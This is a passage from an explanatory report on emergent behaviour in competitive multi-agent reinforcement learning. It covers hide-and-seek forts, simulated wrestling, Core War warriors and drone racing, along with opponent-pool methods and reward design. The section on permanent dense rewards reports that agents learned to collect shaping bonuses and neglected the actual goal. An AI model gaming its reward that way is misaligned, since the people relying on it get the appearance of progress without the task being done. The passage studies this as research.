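# Emergent behaviour in competitive multi-agent training, and why it does not map one-to-one onto the training objective

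## Rewards, policies and three meanings of emergence

In competitive multi-agent training, a machine learning technique, several programs called agents learn by playing against one another. Each agent receives a numerical score for results such as winning, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it scores more. Agents often learn skills that the scoring rule does not specify. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. At each step of the chase, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The scoring rule did not include the boxes in the arena. After about 25 million games, the hiders were moving boxes together and locking them in place as forts.

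Researchers usually call such behaviour "emergent". The word has at least three current meanings, and a claim that is true under one can be false or empty under another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what training uses as input and what it changes.

### Trial, reward, adjustment

The hiders learned by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes part of its surroundings and acts, the surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward, which may be zero for long stretches. One complete game is an episode. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm changes the agent so that actions that went with high reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of episodes. Unlike in the more familiar supervised learning, no one supplies examples with the right answers for the agent to reproduce.

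A person writes the reward, and the usual advice is to specify what the agent should achieve but not how. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for capturing a queen, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Rewards written this way are short, and they leave almost everything the agent does during the game to be learned in training.

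### A game with several learners

The standard model of this situation is the Markov game. Game theorists know it as a stochastic game; *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the two names as labels for one object, of which the Markov decision process, the usual model of a single learner, is the one-agent case. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who trained simulated bodies to wrestle and to block each other's way, define a game between N agents by these parts:

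- a set of states, each of which describes the whole world at one moment, including the position of every agent;
- for each agent, a set of observations, meaning whatever part of the state reaches that agent (a hider does not observe a seeker behind a wall);
- for each agent, a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and what all the agents do;
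- for each agent, a reward function, which turns the state and the action into a number.

"Markov" refers to the transition function: the next state depends on the present state and the present actions, and on nothing earlier.

An agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action it could take. In these experiments the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million of them. Training changes the parameters but not the rules of the game or the reward.

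What training tries to raise is the expected return. For agent i it is

Jᵢ(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ) = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … + γᵀ·rᵢ(T) ]

where rᵢ(t) is the agent's reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that chance decides, such as the starting position and the random element in each agent's choices. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bansal and colleagues set it to 0.995, so that a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one. "Objective" is the general word for the quantity that training pushes up, and in most of these experiments it is this sum.

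The left-hand side of the formula gives the return as a function of every player's policy, as does *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), although each player controls only one policy. A hider's policy therefore has a score only against particular seekers, and one that does perfectly against seekers who never look behind a wall may do badly against seekers who do.

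### What one update does

Both experiments used a policy-gradient method, and the core of it is brief. The algorithm lets the agents play and records what each one observed, what it did and what reward followed. For each recorded action it computes a number A, the advantage, which measures how much better things went afterwards than the agent's average in that situation. It then shifts the parameters in the direction

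g = E[ A · ∇ log π(action | observation) ]

The term after the dot is the change in parameters that most increases the probability of repeating that action after that observation. The action becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the change is larger when A is further from zero. The formula uses only recorded observations, recorded actions and numbers, not a description of the behaviour the designer had in mind. The update therefore strengthens whatever behaviour tended to come before reward, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

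In an invented example, a hider standing next to a box grabs it one time in ten and otherwise runs on. Once, it grabs the box and the episode goes one point better than usual. For a policy with one adjustable number per action and a step size of 0.5, this update raises the chance of grabbing from 10 per cent to about 21 per cent. The update would be the same whether the box blocked a doorway or the seeker just took a wrong turn. If boxes do help, later episodes will on average push the same way and the habit will grow. If they make no difference, later updates will push up and down with no net direction, and how often the hider grabs boxes will depend on its starting rate and on luck. Real training takes far smaller steps and averages over large batches (64,000 short stretches of play at a time in the default hide-and-seek run), which reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it.

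The method is also limited because an update can reinforce only what the agent has already done, even if only by accident. A hider that never touched a box would have no episodes from which to learn that boxes are useful.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergence" in 1877, and there has been little agreement on its meaning since. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) compared definitions from Lewes onward and found no consensus even within research on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word.

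In the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies, markets and weather, emergent behaviour is behaviour that is **hard to foresee from the parts**. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines this precisely for systems made of small parts that change from moment to moment according to a rule. A large-scale feature of such a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, that is, by running the rule step by step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. As far as anyone knows, only simulation can show that the R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, spreads in all directions for 1,103 steps and then settles into a stable state.

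Bedau holds that the need for simulation is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, since even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Bedau also grants that weak emergence is "widespread, the rule rather than the exception", and that most cases of it are of no interest. Similarly, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that people design a neural network's structure and training algorithm, and that every ability the network ends up with is emergent. That seems right, but if every trained ability counts, calling fort-building emergent in this sense doesn't distinguish it from anything else the agents learned, such as walking in a straight line.

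Some philosophers and complexity scientists would tighten the definition for this reason. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the large-scale states must be compressible as well as underivable, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing captures them. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, similarly require a new, simpler description that predicts what the system will do without reference to its small parts. They also observe that people seldom call engineered systems emergent, because somebody designed or trained them to produce the large-scale behaviour. A quartz crystal that generates a voltage under pressure is a clear contrast, since nothing selected the crystal for doing so. A fort-building agent falls between these two cases. Training selected for forts because they kept the hiders out of sight, but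 nobody chose forts as the target.

**Not named in the objective.** A behaviour is emergent in this sense if training produced it and the objective contains no term for it. This report uses the word this way from here on unless otherwise noted. Reading the reward function is enough to check whether a behaviour qualifies. In the hide-and-seek experiment, for example, agents also lost ten points for straying too far outside the play area, so staying inside is not emergent, but their use of boxes is. Emergent behaviour does not have to be surprising. Hiders predictably run from seekers, and this is still emergent because the reward has no term for running away.

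Rogers and Luccioni (2023) criticise this meaning in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*. They count at least four uses of "emergent properties" in writing about language models, one of which is a property that the model shows "despite not being explicitly trained for it". They object that such a claim is very hard to support. The enormous body of text a language model learns from may well contain examples of the supposedly untrained skill, and no reliable method exists for tracing an output back to everything in the text that could have taught it. An ability may therefore look emergent only because the developers did not know what was in their data.

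The objection is strong for language models but much weaker for hide-and-seek. The hiders had no human games to imitate, and the game's score was their only supervision. The complete reward fits in a paragraph, so anyone can check that it contains no term for boxes. This difference matters when evidence from small simulated games is used to support a claim about language models, because it is easy to check that a game's objective does not specify a behaviour, but this may be almost impossible to check for a language model.

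**Appearing suddenly with scale.** In research on language models, the most common definition comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues: an ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extending the trend from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. A standard example is three-digit addition, where Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Researchers dispute whether such jumps come from changes in the models or from all-or-nothing scoring, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This definition compares models of different sizes and does not depend on what the training objective contained.

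The forts are emergent in the objective sense because the reward does not mention them. They are probably emergent in Bedau's sense too, since no one knows how to work out from the rules of the game that hiders will build forts without training them. This is evidence rather than proof, but Bedau accepts the same kind of evidence for the Game of Life. Whether the forts are emergent in the scale sense is not yet known. Testing that would require training agents of several sizes and checking whether fort-building appears abruptly as size increases.

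### What a one-to-one map would require

If behaviour mapped one-to-one onto the objective, each objective would lead to exactly one behaviour, so a designer could tell from the reward what the agents would do. Each behaviour would also come from exactly one objective, so an observer could work out the objective by watching the agents. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

"Behaviour" has to mean something coarser than "policy" here. Otherwise the question is trivial, because hardly any reward would separate two policies that differ only by one degree in the angle of a turn. The failures of the one-to-one mapping worth studying are those in which an ordinary observer would describe what the agents do in different words.

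When different behaviours earn the same return, the training objective alone does not determine which one agents learn. A hider that moves from one blind spot to the next and a hider that stays in a locked fort can both earn a point at every step, so the reward function does not favour either. The objective, arena, opponents, network, algorithm and every chance event of the run together determine the result.

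Behaviour also does not uniquely identify the reward that produced it. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so no amount of observation could distinguish the two objectives. That ambiguity is harmless, but the hide-and-seek arena, which also contained movable ramps, provides a more instructive case. Seekers learned to move ramps up to the forts and jump in, while hiders learned to move the same ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The two teams had opposite rewards, yet both learned to move ramps, so someone who saw only an agent pushing a ramp across the floor could not tell which reward had shaped it. Longer observation would help by showing where the ramp ends up, but the skill alone would still fit either reward.

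Even the running total of reward can be a poor guide to what agents have learned. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered a defence against one of the seekers' tactics. They suggest this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to use it.

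## How an opponent turns a fixed reward into a changing task

For one hider facing one seeker, the hider's expected return is J(πₕ, πₛ), where πₕ is the hider's policy and πₛ is the seeker's. The function J is the same in the last episode as in the first, because neither the reward nor the rules of the arena have changed. The hider's training pushes πₕ towards whatever earns the most against the present seeker. Game theorists call that policy the best response:

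BR(πₛ) = the policy πₕ for which J(πₕ, πₛ) is largest

When the seeker learns something new, πₛ changes, and a different hider policy may become the best response. The reward function still assigns the same reward to each situation, but the hider now encounters different situations. In the policy-gradient update, grabbing a box after a given observation may have a negative advantage early in training and a positive one later, because the seeker now behaves differently.

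### A worked example

In an invented version of hide-and-seek, the hider can keep running, build a fort out of boxes, or lock the arena's ramps in place and then build a fort. The seeker can wander about, chase the hider, or push a ramp up to the hider's position and climb over. The game is zero-sum, so the seeker's return is the hider's return with the sign reversed. This table gives the hider's average return for each combination:

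| Hider | Seeker wanders | Seeker chases | Seeker uses a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Builds a fort | 0.75 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Locks the ramps and builds a fort | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Building a fort takes time, during which the seeker may see the hider, and locking the ramps takes additional time. A fort is therefore slightly worse than running away when the seeker only wanders, and locking the ramps reduces the hider's reward by 0.1 when the seeker is a chaser who would never have used them.

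Suppose the agents take turns, and each one switches to the best response to what the other is doing. If the hider starts by running and the seeker by wandering, play goes through these stages:

| Hider | Seeker | Hider's return | Who can gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Wanders | 0.8 | The seeker gains 1.4 by chasing |
| Runs | Chases | −0.6 | The hider gains 1.3 by building a fort |
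| Builds a fort | Chases | 0.7 | The seeker gains 1.3 by using a ramp |
| Builds a fort | Uses a ramp | −0.6 | The hider gains 1.1 by locking the ramps |
| Locks the ramps and builds a fort | Uses a ramp | 0.5 | Neither |

The process stops there because neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A seeker that went back to wandering or chasing would raise the hider's return to 0.7 or 0.6, and a hider that left the ramps unlocked would lower its own return to −0.6. Such a pair of policies is called a Nash equilibrium. This table has only one, and the agents reach it from any starting pair.

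The hider ends with a lower return than it started with, 0.5 instead of 0.8, although it has become much harder to beat. Its worst result against any of the three seekers is now 0.5, whereas a running hider's could be as low as −0.6. Exploitability measures progress better than return does. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) defines it as the total that the agents could gain if each switched to its best response. In the example, exploitability goes from 1.4 to 1.3, 1.3, 1.1 and finally zero, while the hider's return swings up and down.

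Locking the ramps helps the hider only against a seeker that uses them. Hiders trained with this same reward against three different fixed seekers would learn to run, build a fort or lock the ramps, depending on the seeker. The opponent also affects how strongly the reward favours one behaviour over another. The hider's best and worst choices differ in reward by 1.3 against the chaser but by only 0.1 against the wanderer, so training against the wanderer puts little pressure on the hider to change its behaviour.

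The stages follow roughly the order that Baker and colleagues observed in hide-and-seek, but real agents cannot switch directly from one strategy in a table to another. They change in small steps, and must learn to drag a box into a doorway before they can build a fort.

### From arms races to autocurricula

Biologists described this kind of escalation well before machine learning researchers used it. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs observed that an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, may change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, and so lead to a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, it may become a runaway "arms race". Under their "life-dinner principle", a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. For example, a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only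 misses a meal. A zero-sum reward makes the stakes equal, although one side may still have the harder skill to learn.

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims tried the idea on simulated bodies. Sims's creatures consisted of jointed blocks, and their genes determined both the shape of the body and the network that moved it. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube. After eight simulated seconds, the first received the score

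f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two creatures' distances from the cube. The second creature's score used the same formula with the distances exchanged, so the two always averaged 1. In most runs two species evolved side by side. Each creature fought the champion of the other species' previous generation, and the best fifth of the population bred.

Some of the resulting creatures pushed their opponent away from the cube, while others carried the cube off or covered it with their bodies. The formula rewards keeping the opponent at a distance, through d₂, so this behaviour is not emergent. But it has no term for pinning an opponent down or for batting the cube aside with one arm and catching it with the other.

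The escalation did not always happen. In some of Sims's runs, the lead switched many times as each species evolved an answer to the other. In another, one species learned early to control the cube and the other never found an effective response. Although the species adapted over generations, most individual creatures behaved much the same during a contest whatever their opponent did.

Reinforcement learning had an early success with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned by playing against itself. It was the first program to play competitively with human experts, according to *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). In self-play, the opponent is always about the right strength because it improves when the learner does. It also exposes the learner's own mistakes.

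In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to teach a learner a complex skill in stages. Leibo and colleagues coined "autocurriculum" for a sequence that learners generate themselves by adapting to one another. They illustrate it with a solitaire game on a Go board, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

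Leibo and colleagues distinguish between choosing a strategy and implementing it through a sequence of elementary actions. In the hide-and-seek table, "builds a fort" is a strategy, and moving each box into position is the implementation. Whenever the opponent changes strategy and a new strategy becomes the best response, the agent has to work out how to implement it. The agent then has to explore, even if it always does what currently seems best, because what used to work no longer does. They call this "exploration by exploitation". It can get an agent out of a mediocre habit that it would have kept indefinitely if its surroundings had not changed.

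The challenges in such a sequence may come from outside a learning unit or from within it. A rival's new strategy is an exogenous challenge. An endogenous challenge arises when members of a group compete or fail to coordinate, as when two hiders on one team run for the same box. Leibo and colleagues are especially interested in groups that share a limited resource, such as a fishery, where each member gains by taking more but all of them lose if everyone does. They cite a simulation in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much. This creates a further problem, because punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage and each agent would prefer to leave it to someone else. Cooperation can therefore produce an autocurriculum too, although the worked example contains only exogenous challenges.

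Leibo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and support it with existing examples rather than a new experiment. They leave open whether autocurricula produce sufficiently varied challenges, and they say that new challenges are not guaranteed.

### Cycles

A small change to the worked example would keep it from settling. If the ramps are too heavy to lock, the table loses its bottom row. The first four stages stay the same, but the hider's best response to a seeker with a ramp is now to run, which earns −0.5, while a fort earns −0.6. The seeker then does best to chase, the hider to build a fort, and the seeker to fetch the ramp again. The agents repeat these four stages for as long as training lasts, so whether the trained hider runs or builds forts depends on when training stops.

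As in rock-paper-scissors, every choice in this game loses to some other choice. At equilibrium, both agents therefore vary what they do. The hider runs in 13 games out of 14 and builds a fort in the other, and the seeker uses a ramp in 13 games out of 14 and chases in the other. At those frequencies neither can gain by switching, and the hider's average return is about −0.51. Agents that respond only to each other's latest behaviour never settle on this mixture. They keep cycling through the same strategies, in an autocurriculum that Leibo and colleagues say "endlessly chases its own tail".

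*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) counted cycles of this kind in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Short programs called warriors share one memory, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. The experiment evolved the warriors rather than training them with policy gradients. A language model proposed changes to their code, and selection kept the versions that survived longest and eliminated the most rivals. In every round a new warrior evolved to defeat earlier champions, but the scoring rule never changed.

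In one condition, the new warrior faced only the previous champion. In another, it faced champions from up to ten earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles, in which one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Across 96 runs, training against the longer history produced 77 per cent fewer cycles, so the cycles depended on the training opponents as well as the game.

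### Forgetting and overfitting

Agents can also keep returning to earlier strategies in a game that has a stable end point, because training may overwrite skills they no longer use. A hider that meets only ramp-using seekers gets no practice against chasers, and the updates that improve its ramp-locking may damage its old defence against them. If that happens, a seeker that goes back to chasing will win again. Leibo and colleagues warn that a later generation may lose to an earlier one in this way, allowing behaviour that disappeared long ago to return.

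When an agent stops using a behaviour during training, it may have lost a skill or found a better one. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human players use and later dropped some of them for new variations. The only way to tell whether an agent has lost a skill or improved on it is to test the agent against opponents that the old behaviour used to beat.

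Two agents that train only against each other can also overfit, meaning that each specializes in playing the other. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, April 2026) measured this in a small game of the same name. Two agents move around a grid of 100 tiles and paint the tiles they step on. An agent can also lock the tile it stands on so the opponent cannot take it back. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents have separate networks and learn at the same time.

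Singh tested one of the agents against an opponent that moved at random. After 8,000 episodes the agent won 73.5 per cent of these games. After 12,000 it won only 21.6 per cent, far worse than another random player would have done. Yet its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 per cent throughout. A self-play win rate near 50 per cent can be expected whether the two agents are improving together or getting worse at everything except playing each other.

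Singh describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies, but it cannot be one if the game is only about winning. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against every opponent, including a random one, and this agent lost more than three games in four. One possible explanation is that the agents were not training purely to win. Their reward also included 0.1 for each tile gained and 0.5 for each new lock, and both agents can collect lock bonuses in the same game.

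Singh then replaced the training partner with the random player in 20 per cent of episodes. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the agents won an average of 77.1 per cent of their test games, with results from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the collapse comes from a single run and Singh tested the agents against the same random player used in training. The result shows that agents keep a skill they continue to practise, but not how they would do against a competent opponent they had never played. Adding the random player was also not sufficient by itself. One run that kept it but gave the network unscaled inputs reached a self-play win rate of 97 to 100 per cent, then won 12.6 per cent of its games against the random player.

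An opponent that never changes can produce the same narrowness. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against 294 human-written programs, one at a time. Of these programs, 96.3 per cent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single warrior beat or tied only 27.9 per cent on average.

### Changing whom the agent plays

The usual remedies for cycles, forgetting and overfitting keep the reward fixed and change the opponents. The simplest is to save copies of the agents during training and reuse them as opponents, as Bansal and colleagues did with their simulated wrestlers. If a hider still faces earlier versions of the chaser, training continues to reward it for handling them well.

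Fictitious play, a method from game theory that dates from 1951, does this systematically. In each round the agent finds its best response to the average of everything its opponent has done so far, and then adds that response to its own average:

new average = k/(k+1) × old average + 1/(k+1) × best response

Here k is the number of rounds so far, so after nine rounds the next response counts for a tenth of the total. In the game without locks, a hider that looks only at the latest seeker stops building forts as soon as it meets one that uses a ramp. Under fictitious play, the hider keeps building forts until the seeker has chased in fewer than one in 14 of its past games. Each switch takes longer than the one before, and the averages approach the equilibrium mixture of 13 to one.

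The hider now sometimes runs and sometimes builds in the same situation, which gives the seeker no fixed habit to exploit. Not every network can represent such a policy. Karthikeyan and Pant point out that standard policies in continuous games tend to concentrate on one typical action, which leads them to overfit to recent opponents. They instead use a diffusion model, a kind of network that turns random noise into actions and can represent several distinct alternatives.

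Fictitious play also wastes effort, because many old opponents are now too weak for the agent to learn from. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore selects difficult opponents more often. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) used this method to train three simulated drones to catch a fourth in a net. They chose each past opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the learner's current score against that opponent on a scale from 0 to 1. An opponent against which the learner scores 0.5 therefore appears 25 times as often as one against which it scores 0.9. Half of all episodes still used the latest opponent.

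Pursuers trained only against the latest evader caught the strongest evader in 22.5 per cent of episodes, while pursuers trained against the pool caught it in 88.4 per cent. This comparison favours the pool-trained pursuers, because the strongest evader was also trained by the pool method and they had practised against its predecessors. A fairer test uses an evader from outside the pool, the one trained only against the latest pursuers. Pursuers trained only against the latest evader caught it in 50.9 per cent of episodes, while the pool-trained pursuers caught it in 93.3 per cent.

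Gavin and Bronz also report that one of the pool-trained pursuers often sped ahead for a first attempt while the other two approached more slowly, ready for a second. The pursuers also learned to drive the evader towards the edge of a central zone and catch it as it turned back. The evader lost reward for leaving that zone, but the pursuers' reward had no term for it. An opponent's reward can therefore influence what an agent learns by making the opponent predictable.

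The three drones seldom surrounded the evader, though that might seem the obvious tactic. Gavin and Bronz suggest that evaders were easy to catch directly early in training, and that the pursuers were slow to unlearn the habits they formed then. They also mention that the small zone may have made encirclement unnecessary. If the first explanation is correct, the order in which opponents appeared affected the final behaviour, even though the pool kept old opponents in training.

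The best-known program trained with a prioritised pool is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, which reached the top rank of human players in the strategy game in 2019. DeepMind trained a league of agents at the same time. The main agents had to do well against everyone. Exploiter agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and frozen copies of the exploiters joined the pool. An exploiter could succeed with a trick that any prepared opponent would defeat. The main agents then had to learn the defence, even if they would never have met the trick in games against their own copies.

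A pool has limited room, so someone has to choose which old opponents to keep. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing them in three simple games, including one where a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slow but nimble mouse. One method chose opponents whose games an image-recognition model rated as different from one another. Another held a tournament and chose opponents that were difficult for different rivals.

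Choosing by appearance did about as well as choosing at random. In the chase game, the best cats won 42.0 per cent of their games when the pool was chosen by appearance, 39.5 per cent when it was chosen at random and 56.7 per cent when it was chosen by tournament. The tournament method also typically produced a set of cats that included, for each mouse, at least one cat that could beat it, which the other two methods did not. But it sometimes did worse on a different measure of variety, for example with one of the two players in the table-tennis game Pong. Anne and colleagues thus give some reason to think that a varied pool helps only if its members require different answers, and that two opponents can look different without requiring different answers.

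Facing more opponents over time also seems to narrow the range of behaviour that the reward allows. As Kumar and colleagues ran more rounds of their Core War experiment, the warriors beat or tied a growing share of human-written programs they had not faced before. Warriors from independent runs with different starting programs also became more alike in which human-written programs they could beat, although their code did not become more alike. This convergence was weak. It showed up only in statistics over many runs, and by the fitted trend it would take an exponentially growing number of rounds to complete. Warriors with the same wins and losses may also have used different tactics.

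## Rewarding only the result: wrestling, racing and driving

A designer chooses the opponents and also how much of the game the reward covers. A sparse reward, like the chess program's +1 for a win, comes only with the result. A dense reward comes at every step for things the designer thinks will help, such as moving forward or staying upright. It gives an agent something to learn from before it can win, but it also partly specifies how the agent should play.

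Researchers who train competitive agents combine a reward for winning with other rewards in most of their experiments, although they often argue that rewarding only victory produces richer behaviour. That claim therefore has to be checked against each term of the reward.

### Four games for simulated bodies

In 2017, Bansal and colleagues built four one-against-one games in a physics simulator. The players had one of two bodies: a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints or a humanoid with 17. These were the rewards for the result:

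| Game | Aim | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side before an opponent coming the other way | +1000 for the winner and −1000 for the loser; −1000 each if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent runs for the far side and the other blocks it | Runner: +1000 or −1000. Blocker: −1000 if the runner gets through; otherwise +1000 if the blocker is standing at the end and 0 if it is not |
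| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of a round ring | +1000 for the winner and −1000 for the loser; −1000 each for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | One agent shoots a ball at a goal and the other defends | +1000 for success and −1000 for failure. A successful defender gets 500 more for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing |

An agent that cannot yet walk will hardly ever win any of these. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a dense reward and faded it out:

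rₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·R

Here sₜ is the dense reward at step t, and R is the reward for the result, which is zero until the last step. The weight α fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend, which was usually 10 to 15 per cent of the run. The dense reward combined a bonus for being upright with penalties for effort and hard impacts. Runners and kickers also earned reward for forward speed. Each game added a term based on a distance, such as the runner's distance from its goal or the wrestler's distance from the centre of the ring.

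The agents learned many behaviours that were not part of either reward. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker raised a hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. Ants used their legs to topple each other. The kicker learned to move quickly left and right near the ball, which misled the defender about where the shot would go.

Different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. In one Sumo run, humanoids took up a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another, one wrestler charged while the other waited at the edge of the ring and stepped aside. Both runs used the same body, rules and reward, so the objective did not determine which style of wrestling the agents learned.

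The rewards directly encouraged some of the skills. The early reward covered walking and standing, and Bansal and colleagues found it crucial for learning. The blocker had to be standing to collect its full reward. The two 500-point bonuses rewarded the defender for touching the ball and staying upright, and Bansal and colleagues kept them because they made the defending look more realistic. Standing and touching the ball therefore don't count as emergent in the sense used here, unlike ducking, head-butting and feinting.

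### When the dense reward stays

To test whether fading the dense reward mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept it in full throughout, as well as the reward for the result. In both Sumo and Kick and Defend, the agents whose dense reward had faded beat them by a clear margin.

The agents with the permanent dense reward had learned to collect it. In Sumo they stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring. The defender learned to stay on its feet but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with a fading dense reward easily stopped it.

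The size of the bonus helps explain this. A humanoid wrestler received five points for each step it stayed upright, so 200 steps of standing earned as much as a win, before discounting. A quick victory would also have ended the match and stopped the bonus. The experiment shows that a large, permanent dense reward can lead agents to neglect the goal it was meant to serve, but not whether a much smaller one would have the same effect.

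### Opponents and wind

Bansal and colleagues also tested how far back the saved opponents in Sumo should go, from the latest version only to the whole history. Agents trained in each way then played each other, with these average results:

| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of the history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
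| Latest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version gave the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best alternative differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant flailing in a small ring is still a useful opponent, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. Changing how opponents were chosen more than doubled the humanoid's win rate, even though the reward stayed the same.

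Bansal and colleagues also tested whether wrestling had taught the humanoids anything useful outside it. They put a humanoid trained in Sumo in the arena by itself and hit it with simulated gusts of wind, which it had never met in training. They did the same to a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. At the lowest force, the wrestler lasted an average of 372 steps out of a maximum of 500, and the walker lasted 179. At three times that force, the averages were 123 and 95.

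The wrestler had clearly learned to keep its balance against more than just one particular opponent. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the wrestler had practised holding its ground under pushes, while the walker had practised moving forward undisturbed. A fairer comparison would have been with a humanoid trained alone to stand under random pushes.

### Racing drones

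Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, made a more direct comparison of sparse and dense rewards. They trained small drones in simulation to race in pairs through a series of gates, then flew the trained policies on real 32-gram drones. They describe the reward as one for winning, but it had four parts:

- 10 points for passing a gate while ahead, or 5 while behind
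- 50 points for completing a lap while ahead
- a penalty that grew with the square of the turning rates the agent commanded
- a penalty of 2 points for a crash that ended the flight, or 0.1 for lesser contact

On a track with six gates, a drone that led for a whole lap earned 110 points before penalties, and one that trailed throughout earned 30. The drones therefore received rewards for progress towards the result, but only at the gates. The reward had no term for speed, overtaking or blocking.

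The usual reward in drone racing is much denser. At every step the drone receives

dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

where dₜ is its distance from the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones with each kind of reward, both alone and against an opponent. The dense version with an opponent also included a reward for overtaking.

For drones trained alone, the dense reward was better on an open track. On a figure-of-eight course, laps took 4.76 seconds with the dense reward and 5.29 with the sparse one. With obstacles on that course, the dense-reward drones failed all 50 of their three-lap runs, while the sparse-reward drones completed 98 per cent. Neither kind completed any runs on a harder course with obstacles.

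The obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it. Pasumarti and colleagues say that the dense reward discourages this. Under the reward formula, a drone that backs away by two metres loses two points and regains them when it returns, so apart from discounting, the detour doesn't change its total reward. But the loss comes first, and an agent that has never got past the obstacle has no experience of what follows. The dense reward therefore seems to have hindered exploration more than it changed which route was best.

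By contrast, the drones trained with the sparse reward and an opponent won an average of 91 per cent of their simulated races across all tracks and opponents. They beat the dense-reward drones trained alone in all 50 races on the open figure-of-eight and in 42 of 50 on the harder open course. They also coped with the obstacle courses. Arriving second at a gate halves the reward, so training against a rival encourages speed even without a term for it.

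So the benefit came from combining the sparse reward with an opponent. The sparse reward did not produce faster flight by itself, and adding an opponent to the dense reward often made the drones lose more.

The winning policy also adjusted to its rival. In simulation it averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent crashed, when the points for being ahead were safe. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate, and the drone behind hit the frame. Pasumarti and colleagues call this a learned block. That reading is plausible, but they describe only one such manoeuvre in detail, and a wide line can also be an ordinary racing mistake.

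### When a pure reward for winning works

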